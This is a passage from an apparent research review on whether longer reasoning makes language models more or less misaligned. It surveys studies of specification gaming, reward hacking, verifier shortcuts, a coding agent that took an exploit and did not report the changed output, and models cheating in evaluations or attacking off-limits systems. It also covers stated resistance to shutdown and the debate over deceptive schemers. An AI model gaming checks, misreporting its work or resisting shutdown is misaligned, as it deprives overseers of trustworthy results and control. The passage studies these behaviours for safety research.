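A model's reasoning can clearly work in a user's favour against the model's own rules, but there is little evidence so far that longer reasoning makes this happen more often. If a model really does search for excuses, longer reasoning should raise compliance by giving it more chances to find one. Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, so their results can't show an effect of length. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that jailbreaks nearly always succeeded more often with reasoning switched on, and that models often justified their answers as educational, but comparing on with off doesn't show what happens as a trace gets longer. When Wu and colleagues varied the length, refusal rates stayed almost flat. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* likewise found that forcing models to reason past their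 natural stopping point did not loosen their early decisions.

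## More reasoning and the model's own misaligned tendencies

Even when a model jailbreaks itself, it is responding to a user's harmful request. But a model may also cheat, deceive or object to being switched off when the request is innocent. In those cases there is no external adversary, and premises 4 and 5 predict that longer reasoning will make the behavior worse.

Researchers have tested how extra reasoning affects a model's misaligned tendencies by asking models what they would prefer, by asking them what a person should do, and by giving them tasks and recording what they did. Results from one kind of test don't establish how a model will respond in the others. A model that says it would accept being shut down might still resist, and one that recommends honesty to a user might still misreport its own work.

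### What models say about shutdown and about themselves

Gema and colleagues based their self-preservation result on multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had collected to test for advanced AI risks. One question is how the model feels about its developers' decision to unplug it now that they have built a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1.

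Claude Sonnet 4's answers also changed in content as they got longer. With reasoning off, it tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing to operate, but usually treated the question as a practical decision about a useful tool. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote in emotional terms about losing the ability to help people, but often questioned whether this preference was real or simulated.

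That doubt makes the result hard to classify. The short denial may be a stock answer from training, in which case reasoning merely removed it. Or the model may have come up with a preference because it had thousands of tokens for introspection. Either way, the test measures only what a model says about an imaginary shutdown.

The shutdown questions were one of 15 safety tasks, and Gema and colleagues concentrated on them because their trends were clear. Most of the other trends were flat or noisy. On questions about accepting correction, several models gave worse answers when they reasoned at all, but reasoning for longer made little difference. With so many combinations of task and model, a clear slope or two could appear by chance, although a fall of 13 points is large enough to take seriously. The wording of Claude's prompts also changed with the budget, from "don't think" up to "ultrathink",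 so reasoning length was not the only thing that varied.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite trend on a different kind of self-interest. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool in which one AI model writes test scenarios, plays them out with the model under test and grades the results. One test asks a model to judge neutrally when one of the options is its own, such as when choosing the best of several research paper abstracts, one of which it supposedly wrote. More reasoning generally reduced Claude Sonnet 4's bias towards itself, with the biggest drop between medium and high effort.

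The model increasingly recognized the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than becoming a fairer judge. Gupta and colleagues also mention that high effort notably affected whether the model encouraged users' delusions, apparently for the better. In this effort test they gave the tool no examples of biased behaviour to work from, so the reduction in bias started from a fairly low rate.

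The difference may arise because a judge with a stake in the outcome is breaking a familiar rule, and a model that reasons for longer has more chance to notice. No such rule applies to the shutdown question, which is only about how the model feels. Reasoning helped against jailbreaks in similar cases, where the model had a clear rule but had not yet noticed that it applied.

### Advice about honesty

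The most systematic evidence that reasoning can improve behaviour comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on everyday dilemmas in which honesty requires a sacrifice. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. That person can honestly correct the manager and give up a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000, or accept the praise and say nothing. A second set of dilemmas, which the researchers adapted from existing ones, includes a video game player who can win a match by exploiting a bug.

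Yuan and colleagues had models choose between options A and B in a dilemma. They measured the probability the model gave to each letter, either straight after the dilemma or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of deliberation. Without deliberation, the models already favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Deliberation made them more honest in all the model families tested, and longer deliberation generally increased honesty further. People seem to become less honest when they have more time to deliberate, since time pressure made them more honest in the experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite.

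The effect of reasoning length is less certain than the effect of reasoning at all. The evidence for it comes mainly from open models with up to 30 billion parameters, most of which were not specially trained for long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger reasoning model, at low, medium and high reasoning levels. Reasoning made it more honest too, but the level made little difference.

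An obvious explanation is that the models needed time to find good arguments for honesty. To test this, Yuan and colleagues took reasoning traces from one model, cut them off before they revealed the decision, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess the outcome. Half the traces ended in honest recommendations and half in deceptive ones. Gemini identified about 97% of the honest ones but only 53% of the deceptive ones.

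Yuan and colleagues describe Gemini's accuracy on the deceptive cases as no better than chance and conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the decision. This understates how well the traces predict the decision, because a rater guessing at random would not also get 97% of the honest cases right. Overall, Gemini was right about 75% of the time, and its predictions of deception were nearly always correct. But about half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that seemed to be leading to an honest one.

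The researchers think reasoning makes the model more honest because deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. They compare the model's possible answers to a landscape in which honesty occupies a large region and deception a few small ones, so a disturbance is more likely to push the model out of deception than into it. On this view, reasoning is itself a disturbance that moves the model around the landscape as it writes, and the model tends to end up in the honest region whatever arguments it gives.

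To test this, they reworded the dilemmas, sampled new answers and added random noise to the models' internal activity. Each time, deceptive answers switched to honest at a higher rate than honest answers switched to deceptive. The resampling result is weaker evidence than it looks, because on average the rarer kind of answer will always switch at a higher rate. Suppose a model first answers honestly in 80 dilemmas out of 100 and deceptively in 20. The second answers come from the same process, so on average equal numbers should switch in each direction. If eight switch each way, 40% of the deceptive answers have changed but only 10% of the honest ones.

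The noise test has less of this problem because the second answer comes from a disturbed model. Yuan and colleagues also blended the internal states from pairs of traces that had reached the same decision. In Gemma-3-12B, the decision changed somewhere along about 15% of the paths between deceptive traces, and along none of the paths between honest ones. In a small Qwen model, the decision didn't change along either kind of path until the researchers added noise, and then the difference between the two kinds was modest. Reasoning also turned deception into honesty in mostly different dilemmas for each model, which suggests that the landscape depends on the details of a model's training.

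The idea is useful even if the evidence for it is incomplete, because it shows how longer reasoning could improve behaviour without any search for better arguments. Suppose that during each sentence of reasoning, a model leaning towards deception switches to honesty with probability a, and a model leaning towards honesty switches to deception with probability b. If a share h₀ of its first answers are honest, the share after n sentences is

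hₙ = h* + (h₀ − h*) · (1 − a − b)ⁿ

where h* = a / (a + b) is the level at which the share settles. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.01, a model that starts at 80% honest reaches 84% after 4 sentences, 89% after 16 and 91% after 64. (These rates are hypothetical.)

But a model that starts at 95% with the same switching rates gets worse, also settling at 91%. In this account, longer reasoning moves a model from its first reaction towards its long-run habits. That is an improvement only if the long-run habits are better, and they may not be, even without an outside attacker.

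All these results concern advice. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's recommendation doesn't show what it would do under stress, and a model that advises someone else to give up a raise loses nothing itself.

### Profit and ambiguous warnings

A business setting gives models a more direct reason to bias their judgment. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) cast eight reasoning models as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board. Some prompts also told the model that its primary objective was to maximize profitability and warned it against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones.

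Across 3,600 trials, the profit objective raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share of cases that the models recommended taking to the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini shifted by 20.7 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed.

More than 99% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the risks. But the share arguing that investigating the problem would make financial sense fell from 56.0% without the profit objective to 46.1% with it, while the share using financial reasons to dismiss the problem rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. This looks like rationalization, so if the asymmetry argument is right, a model with more room to reason should do more of it.

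A small follow-up found the opposite. The profit objective made o4-mini about 20 points more likely to dismiss the risk at low and default effort, but only 3 points more likely at high effort. The models that had resisted the profit objective in the main experiment also resisted it at every effort level. The paper suggests the bias comes from a shallow habit that deeper reasoning can override, but it gives no figure for Grok 3 Mini, the other strongly affected model in the follow-up.

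The follow-up used only ten trials for each combination of conditions, and the paper rightly calls it preliminary. Even if each rate combines ten trials on each of the three documents, the standard error of the difference between two rates is about 13 points when both are near 50%. The standard error of a change in that difference is about 18 points, so chance alone could easily produce a fall from 20 points to 3. Several other measures, such as the model's assessment of the risk's severity, moved in the same direction, but they came from the same runs and add little independent evidence.

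The pressure here isn't purely internal either, because whoever writes the prompt supplies the profit objective. According to So, however, the models weren't simply obeying, since an equally forceful instruction to prioritize safety didn't shift their judgments at all. In the same test, telling models to use "sound business judgment" made them dismiss risks about as readily as telling them to maximize profit. The tendency to dismiss risks seems to be a disposition of the models, even if it takes an instruction to bring it out.

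### Gaming tasks at low and high effort

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran the broadest test of what models do, and found a weak overall increase in specification gaming as reasoning effort increased. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent on the last day of the quarter can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, the model has to write several summaries, but one of the task files is empty, and a loose automatic check will accept an invented summary. In a third, a customer service bot can protect its ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. Two settings are multiple-choice questions, so they record choices rather than actions.

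The study compared budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "low" and "high" effort levels for the other models. All six models gamed more at the higher level, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models. If effort made no difference, all six would game more at the higher level only once in 64 times. But the models faced the same eight settings, so a quirk in one setting could have affected several models at once.

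The averages also hide considerable variation across models and settings. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. In the sales setting, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales when they reasoned for longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more. All the models had the same opportunity to cheat, and any pressure to do so came from the model and its task.

The two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as they did at high effort, so their gaming fell with a little reasoning and rose again with a lot. Whether reasoning seems to help or hurt these models therefore depends on which two settings one compares. Perhaps a short period of reasoning is enough to catch an instinctive exploit, while a longer one gives the model time to find a deliberate exploit or to reason its way back to the one it had rejected.

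Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that don't require much ability so they could compare weak models with strong ones. The asymmetry argument predicts little or no rise for such easy exploits. Their results don't show how effort affects exploits that are hard to find.

### Real solutions and fake ones

The steepest rise in gaming comes from a set of logic puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, labels each one eastbound or westbound, and requires a short rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models just listed the eastbound trains by name instead of looking for a rule. A program that checks only whether the answer puts each train in the right group will accept the list.

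They caught these shortcuts by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of the old names doesn't. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini's shortcuts rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high (their breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83). Real solutions became more common too. The numbers in the table are calculated from their results, and the counts of solved and failed puzzles are approximate because the paper gives rounded percentages.

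| Effort | Tokens used | Solved properly | Gamed | Failed without gaming | Gamed, as a share of puzzles not solved properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 million | 550 | 0 | 450 | 0% |
| Medium | 4.9 million | 680 | 32 | 290 | 10% |
| High | 13.1 million | 795 | 84 | 120 | 41% |

Between low and high effort, the number of answers that a simple checker would accept rose by about 330, but about a quarter of that improvement was fake. A developer who looked only at the checker's score would correctly conclude that the model had improved with effort, but would overestimate by how much.

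The last column matters most for the asymmetry argument. If a model solves a share s of the puzzles properly and games a share g of the rest, its overall gaming rate is

(1 − s) · g

More reasoning effort raised the share of puzzles solved (s), which left fewer occasions for gaming, but it raised the share of unsolved puzzles that were gamed (g) much faster. This pattern need not continue. If GPT-5-mini solved 95% of the puzzles and still gamed 41% of the rest, its overall gaming rate would fall to about 2%. Extra reasoning could then make a model game less overall even if it were just as likely to cheat when stuck.

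Two models with similar success can differ greatly in g. GPT-5 solved about 82% of the puzzles properly, slightly more than GPT-5-mini at high effort, and used 9.4 million tokens. But it took only four shortcuts, about 2% of the puzzles it didn't solve. An open model, OLMo-3 32B, used 16 million tokens and took none. So a large amount of reasoning isn't enough by itself to produce gaming.

Helff and colleagues suggest that extra compute lets a model search through more strategies, including those that exploit the checker. That may be right, but listing the trains takes little ingenuity, and GPT-5-mini could have done it at low effort. Another possibility is that the extra compute mainly helps the model find out that it has failed. At low effort, it may have submitted the first plausible rule without checking it properly. With more reasoning, it could discover that the rule was wrong, and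 only then would it have a reason to look for something else. Both explanations predict more gaming with more effort.

### Shortcuts that come late

Coding agents seem to behave similarly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that leading models typically begin a hard programming problem honestly, then search the project's history for the answer when they get stuck. They rarely search for the answer on easy problems. Long reasoning and cheating will therefore tend to occur together even if neither causes the other, because hard problems lead to both.

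The pattern also suggests a simple way for extra effort to increase cheating. A model with a small budget may run out before it resorts to cheating. One annotated run of DeepSeek v4 Pro, in the Alignment Forum post *why do models task game*, shows this happening. The model had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. It noticed early that the automatic checks wouldn't catch a change in appearance, but decided to keep the charts the same. It later considered and rejected the exploit again, and twice undid changes that would have altered the charts.

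Then, after discarding all its work and starting over, the model said it had spent too much time on the task. It chose a version that took 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7% of the original output, and it didn't mention the difference when describing the change. This is close to the search that resumes after a veto, except that here the model eventually stopped applying the veto. The behavior was rare, occurring in 2 of 77 runs, and the example doesn't show how often more effort would lead to the same result.

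Recognizing that something is cheating doesn't reliably stop a model from doing it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems while staying within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that was off limits. Models sometimes reasoned about whether an action would be cheating, then held back in some cases and went ahead in others.

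The models often cheated without reasoning about it at all. Claude Opus 4.7 chooses when to reason, and it rarely did so just before the action that broke the rules. A higher effort setting will do little to restrain the model if all the extra tokens go into solving the problem and none into checking whether an action breaks the rules. UK AISI compared models but didn't vary their effort. It found that more capable models were no more likely to try to cheat, and it thinks the details of each model's training matter more than its capability.

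### Where the tendency comes from

The asymmetry argument predicts a rise only in models that already have a misaligned tendency. There is good evidence that training can create one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and all four gamed more afterwards, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Gaming roughly quadrupled on average in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. This training commonly includes coding problems, so the models may have learned to game them there.

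These before-and-after comparisons mix willingness to cheat with ability to cheat. Some of the original models made so little progress in the harder settings that they never reached the point where they could cheat. The smallest increase, 32%, came from a model that had already learned from other models' reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began.

The train puzzles allow a cleaner test. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on them for about 500 steps, varying only the program that checked the answers. One copy was rewarded by a simple checker, and the other by a strict checker that renamed the trains first. Around step 250, the first copy's score on the simple checker began to diverge from its score on the strict one. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The second copy never developed a gap.

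This is strong evidence that a flawed checker can teach a model to cheat, at least in a small model on one kind of puzzle. It doesn't show what happens when a trained model reasons for longer, because the two copies differed in their rewards, not their effort levels. But it raises the possibility that the reward, rather than the location of the optimizer, explains why effort increases gaming in some models. Some training of this kind seems to leave a model honest. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

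*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) measured internal activity linked to gaming in models with different degrees of misalignment. In partly misaligned models, this activity was higher when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The difference was smaller in the most misaligned models, and reasoning didn't create misalignment in models that had none. These results fit the prediction well, but they concern activity inside the model, which may or may not lead to a bad action.

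### Telling the model not to

If a model games a task because it misunderstands what the user wants, a plain instruction should fix the problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to use the exploit in each setting, for example not to choose which customers got the rating link. Gaming fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed in the first place. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less in the coding settings, where one of the tests demanded a wrong answer.

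Giving models an honest way out of impossible tasks, such as a command to give up on a coding problem, greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect on gaming by the others or slightly increased it. It worked best in the data entry setting, where telling models to skip any task they couldn't do brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok, which was at 7%. Some apparent cheating may therefore come from models treating a submission as required.

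These instructions named the exact exploit, which a real user usually couldn't do. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, tested a more general instruction to produce valid results. The instruction reduced gaming by only 6.2 percentage points, on a benchmark where more than half of the submitted solutions involved gaming. DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed 8.3 points more often with the instruction than without it.

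Clear rules allowed extra reasoning to help against prompt injections, and they might also allow it to help against gaming. An experiment could test this by giving the model the same instruction at low and high effort. If the instruction reduced gaming more at high effort, the model would be using its extra reasoning to apply the rule. If it reduced gaming less, the model would probably be using that reasoning to find a way around the rule, as the asymmetry argument implies.

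### Why the direction varies

Bad behaviour increased most clearly when a flawed measure rewarded it, as in the train puzzles. The decreases mostly occurred when the model was giving a judgment and a familiar norm applied, such as honesty or avoiding conflicts of interest. This pattern is suggestive, but the experiments also differed in which models they used, how they controlled reasoning and whether they measured words or actions. The pattern also does not hold everywhere, since the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales at high effort even though those sales counted towards their quota.

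When the source of misalignment is internal, extra reasoning can therefore increase or decrease misaligned behavior. The model can use the compute to act on the misaligned tendency, but also to apply its knowledge of the rules and attempt the task honestly. Premise 4 can be true of a model while premise 5 is false, and both can change between one effort level and the next. A developer can't make a model safe from its own tendencies just by giving it less time to think. The two Claude models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested without reasoning gamed more in that condition than with a small reasoning budget.

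## Whether the misbehaving model is optimizing for anything

Premise 4 of the asymmetry argument holds only if a misbehaving model picks its plans because they lead to the bad result. If the model instead acts out of habit or confusion, and its behaviour still gets worse with more reasoning, the cause must be something other than a stronger search.

### Search, habit, stated preference and error

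A searching model compares possible actions and chooses the ones that bring about a particular result. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) records a clear example from AI agents playing a version of Among Us inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are impostors, who secretly kill the others, called crewmates, and lie about it in meetings. The crewmates win by finishing their missions or voting out both impostors. In one match, the impostors stopped killing for eight steps while they watched for an opportunity. They wrote in their plans that "killing now risks losing game" and that one mission remained. They then killed another crewmate, got the group to vote out an innocent player, and won.

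The game assigned that goal, so planning towards it isn't a misaligned tendency. But a model that planned the same way for an unintended goal would be the optimizer premise 4 describes. More reasoning should strengthen such behaviour, because the model can compare more options and predict their consequences better.

A habit can look as purposeful as optimization. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mentions an agent in a platform game that learned to travel right instead of going for the coin. The comment attributes this to a wrong objective, but a simple rule to keep moving right would produce the same behaviour. If the agent is following a rule, more compute won't strengthen it. Reasoning may even give a language model a chance to override such a habit. The Claude models that gamed tasks at least as often with reasoning off as at high effort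 probably had such habits, since with reasoning off they had no trace in which to look for an exploit.

Voicing a preference is different again, because the model only answers a question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same two-option question about being disconnected in 30 attempts, and its choice changed on almost every attempt. They picked this example because its answers varied unusually widely, but it is still a reason for caution about the earlier finding that the model accepted shutdown less often when it reasoned for longer. More reasoning can shift such answers in either direction, and a shift supports the asymmetry argument only if the preference also affects what the model does.

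Random errors serve no goal and often work against the model's actual goal. Ahn and colleagues describe a game in which the small model Qwen3.5-9B, playing an impostor, defended itself in a meeting by saying that it was the impostor. In another case, the same model called off a kill because it thought there were two witnesses, neither of whom was in the game. More reasoning should reduce errors like these if the model uses it to check its work, but a longer trace also contains more steps that can go wrong.

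A coding agent that deletes a failing test could be doing any of these things except stating a preference, and counting deletions at each effort level doesn't show which one it is doing.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues tried to separate purposeful failures from erratic ones by running a model many times on the same task. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while one that is merely unreliable should fail in different ways. Their title refers to a hypothesis that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, or more like a "hot mess". They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

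error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour. Variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that average. Their main measure, error incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model always makes the same errors and 1 if its errors come entirely from variance. On coding tasks, each software test is scored 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The table compares two hypothetical models on ten tests.

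| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same two tests in every run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test in a random 20% of runs | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

Both models fail equally often. Hägele and colleagues would compare the first row to systematic misalignment and the second to industrial accidents.

For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on probabilities:

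E[CE(y, f)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here f is the set of probabilities the model gives to the options in one run, f̄ is the normalized geometric mean of those probabilities over all runs, and y is the distribution with all its weight on the correct answer. CE is the cross-entropy error, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance.

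The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Error incoherence was higher on questions with longer average reasoning, both for graduate-level science questions and for safety questions about matters such as self-preservation. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects, it rose with the number of actions. The rate of increase differed between models. In coding, o3-mini's errors were the most consistent at the start but became inconsistent fastest. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones got more answers right.

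Hägele and colleagues also removed the answer options from the safety questions. Bias has no clear meaning for open-ended answers, so they converted the answers into vectors and measured only how widely the vectors scattered. The scatter generally grew as reasoning got longer, too.

### A model trained to imitate an optimizer

In the experiment closest to premise 4, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to copy an optimizer. The optimizer walked downhill in small steps of fixed length on the function

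f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

which has its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the slope much steeper in some directions than in others. The transformers saw 20,000 such walks, minus a tenth held back for testing, and learned to write out the next step as digits. The researchers then let each transformer take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

Error incoherence rose as the walks got longer. Larger transformers ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target faster than they learned to follow it reliably.

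This usefully demonstrates that a process can head for a target and still produce scattered results. It is weak evidence about misaligned goals, though, because the training data contained only one target, the correct one. RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that the small transformers had a large bias because they lacked ability, and that nobody would call them misaligned. A coauthor of the "Hot Mess" paper replied that trends measured in toy systems often extrapolate well to much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments.

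### Naturally longer reasoning and larger budgets

Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain why long reasoning goes with inconsistent errors. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each science question at the median reasoning length, and the runs on each coding task at the median number of actions. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence, although both halves scored about equally well.

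Hägele and colleagues got a different result when they gave the models larger reasoning budgets on the science questions. Accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They stress that the natural variation had a much stronger effect than the budgets did.

The two findings are compatible. A model that reasons for unusually long under the same setting may be confused, while a larger budget gives the model more room to reason whether it is confused or not. The budget result is the one relevant to the asymmetry argument, and it provides no evidence that extra reasoning makes failures more erratic.

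It also doesn't show that extra reasoning makes a model more systematically misaligned. Suppose a larger budget reduces total error from 0.40 to 0.30 and error incoherence from 60% to 55%. The remaining errors are a little more consistent, but squared bias has fallen from 0.16 to 0.135. The result would support premise 5 only if squared bias rose and measured misbehaviour rather than wrong answers about science.

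Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger reasoning budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes. As a rough check, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning. This frequency had no clear relation to error incoherence on science questions, and on general knowledge questions incoherence was higher when "Wait" was more frequent. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced incoherence more reliably. For o4-mini, variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers averaged. An agent often can't use this method because it can't undo an action and try again.

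*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the natural variation. A long argument may be able to justify more of a question's options than a short one, which might justify only one or two. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This is plausible, but if it were the whole explanation, larger budgets should also have made answers more varied, and mostly they didn't.

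### What inconsistent failures say about goals

The way Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence causes a technical problem. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that if a model names a single answer in each run, and its most common answer is correct, the bias nearly vanishes and all the error counts as variance. In general, error incoherence is then approximately

(1 − share of runs with the most common answer) / (1 − share of runs with the correct answer)

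A model that is right in 98% of runs therefore has an incoherence score of about 100%, and so does one that is right in 60%. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 60% of runs and the right one in 30% scores 57%. So a model can look more incoherent just because it is right more often.

On four alternative measures, the largest model in every family was more coherent than the smallest. This undermines the claim by Hägele and colleagues that larger models are often more incoherent. That claim was already weak, since their own results showed larger models becoming more coherent on easy questions. The alternative measures cast less doubt on the findings about reasoning length, because the main results for the leading models used a probability for each option, and the split within each question compared runs of similar accuracy.

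More basically, inconsistency between runs doesn't rule out optimization within a run. The hypothetical coding agent uses any exploit it finds. If misbehaving counts as the error, the agent has an error incoherence of 82% when it considers 10 plans and misbehaves in 18% of runs, and 13% when it considers 100 plans and misbehaves in 87% of runs. It searches deliberately in both cases, and its failures look erratic with 10 plans only because the search usually finds no exploit.

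Some optimizers also vary their behaviour on purpose. Another commenter on RobertM's post notes that the best strategy in many games is to randomize. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move a third of the time, and a measure of consistency between runs would count much of its skill as noise. Consistent failure doesn't establish a goal. As RobertM says, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this definition.

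RobertM also argues that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that hide a harmful goal until they can act on it. He told a commenter that such models would look friendly while researchers were measuring them. One of the paper's authors disagreed, saying that a schemer easily fits the framework as a source of bias because it consistently achieves an outcome that people don't want. RobertM seems to have the better case, because a schemer that behaves well throughout a test leaves only its ordinary mistakes to measure, and these could be as scattered as any other model's.

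The authors conceded part of the criticism. They apologized for a hastily written blog post, revised it to refer to "error incoherence", and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. One author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. They also acknowledged in the revised post that the method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can measure about hidden goals. But they defended the main inference, arguing that a model whose unwanted behaviour comes mostly from variance isn't pursuing the same unwanted goal in every copy and at every moment, and is safer than one that is.

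A commenter who defended the paper argued that a capable model with a fixed wrong goal would know the best way to reach it and would usually do the same thing each time, while a model that picked a new goal every day would keep undoing its own work. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against a competent optimizer with a wrong goal, though the commenter called the evidence from these experiments extremely weak. The argument works best for long projects that need many runs to work toward the same goal, and is much less reassuring about a coding agent that needs only one run to find an exploit.

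*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes looking at the causes of failures instead of their consistency. An agent may lose track of an instruction over a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still act badly because of its values. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistent failures in long runs. Repeating the instruction just before the agent acts could test this, but the post reports no such test. If the prediction is right, a model with no unintended goal could still misbehave more the longer it works.

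### An impostor with more time to think

Extra reasoning does not always help a model that has a goal. Ahn and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as the impostor with its reasoning effort raised to high and the rest of the set-up unchanged. They played 24 matches, two against each of 12 models as crewmates, and its win rate fell from 58% (14 wins) to 21% (5 wins). A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. At the original effort setting, GPT-5-mini had won between 46% and 67% of its matches in each of four set-ups, so 21% is well below its usual range.

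The impostor's plans suggest why. It repeatedly put off killing to wait for a moment without witnesses, while the crewmates kept working on their missions. It made kills in only two of its five wins. It won the other three because the match reached the step limit, which counts as a win for the impostors.

Ahn and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it comes from one model in one game. The game also assigned the deceptive goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning strengthens a misaligned tendency. It does show that a model can reason longer about a goal and pursue it less successfully. The extra reasoning apparently went into avoiding detection, which is only part of winning.

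That is only partly reassuring. Waiting was risky because the crewmates were close to finishing their missions. A deceptive agent without a deadline might lose nothing by waiting until nobody was watching, and the same caution would make it harder to catch.

### Behaviour the argument can cover

The asymmetry argument can't explain cheating out of habit, answers about shutdown that lead to no action, or lapses such as forgetting an instruction. Reasoning effort may change how often these happen, but not by giving an optimizer more compute.

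The argument can cover cases in which a model compares options by their results and an unwanted option comes out best. The shortcuts in the train puzzles are good candidates, because a simple checker gives a list of names the same score as a real rule. The coding run in which DeepSeek v4 Pro went back to an exploit it had rejected is another. Even these cases are uncertain, because the model could have learned a habit in training of falling back on a shortcut whenever it gets stuck. Search would be the better explanation if the model found a new exploit after someone blocked the old one.

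The bias-variance results don't count against these candidates, because specification gaming depends on a measure that rewards the wrong thing, and Hägele and colleagues thought the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully misspecified. They split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. They expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink towards zero as models improve. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that the second kind would dominate and that a more capable model would then fail in the same way more consistently.

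## Other explanations and how to tell them apart

Even when a model does search for an unwanted option, the asymmetry argument isn't the only possible reason that extra reasoning makes the model misbehave more and attacks succeed less often. If something else explains both trends, then whether the optimizer is an external adversary or the model itself adds nothing to the explanation. Five other explanations are serious candidates, and each makes a prediction that differs from the asymmetry argument's.

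### Five rivals

Reasoning may amplify whatever training rewarded. Developers reward models for resisting attacks, and flawed tests sometimes reward them for gaming the tests, so longer reasoning could strengthen both habits. In that case, the effect of extra reasoning on safety depends on the model's training, regardless of whether the pressure comes from an adversary or the model itself. If developers had rewarded a model for obeying every instruction it came across, longer reasoning would make it easier to hijack, even if the attacker's effort stayed the same, whereas the asymmetry argument predicts that it would become harder to hijack.

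Another possibility is that extra reasoning helps when there is a written rule to follow. Prompt injection tests often include one, such as an instruction to ignore commands in web pages, while gaming tests often leave the model to infer it. Ambiguous policies explain some of the failures against attackers. If this explanation is right, stating the rule should make extra reasoning protect against the model's own tendencies too, and removing it should weaken the protection against attackers.

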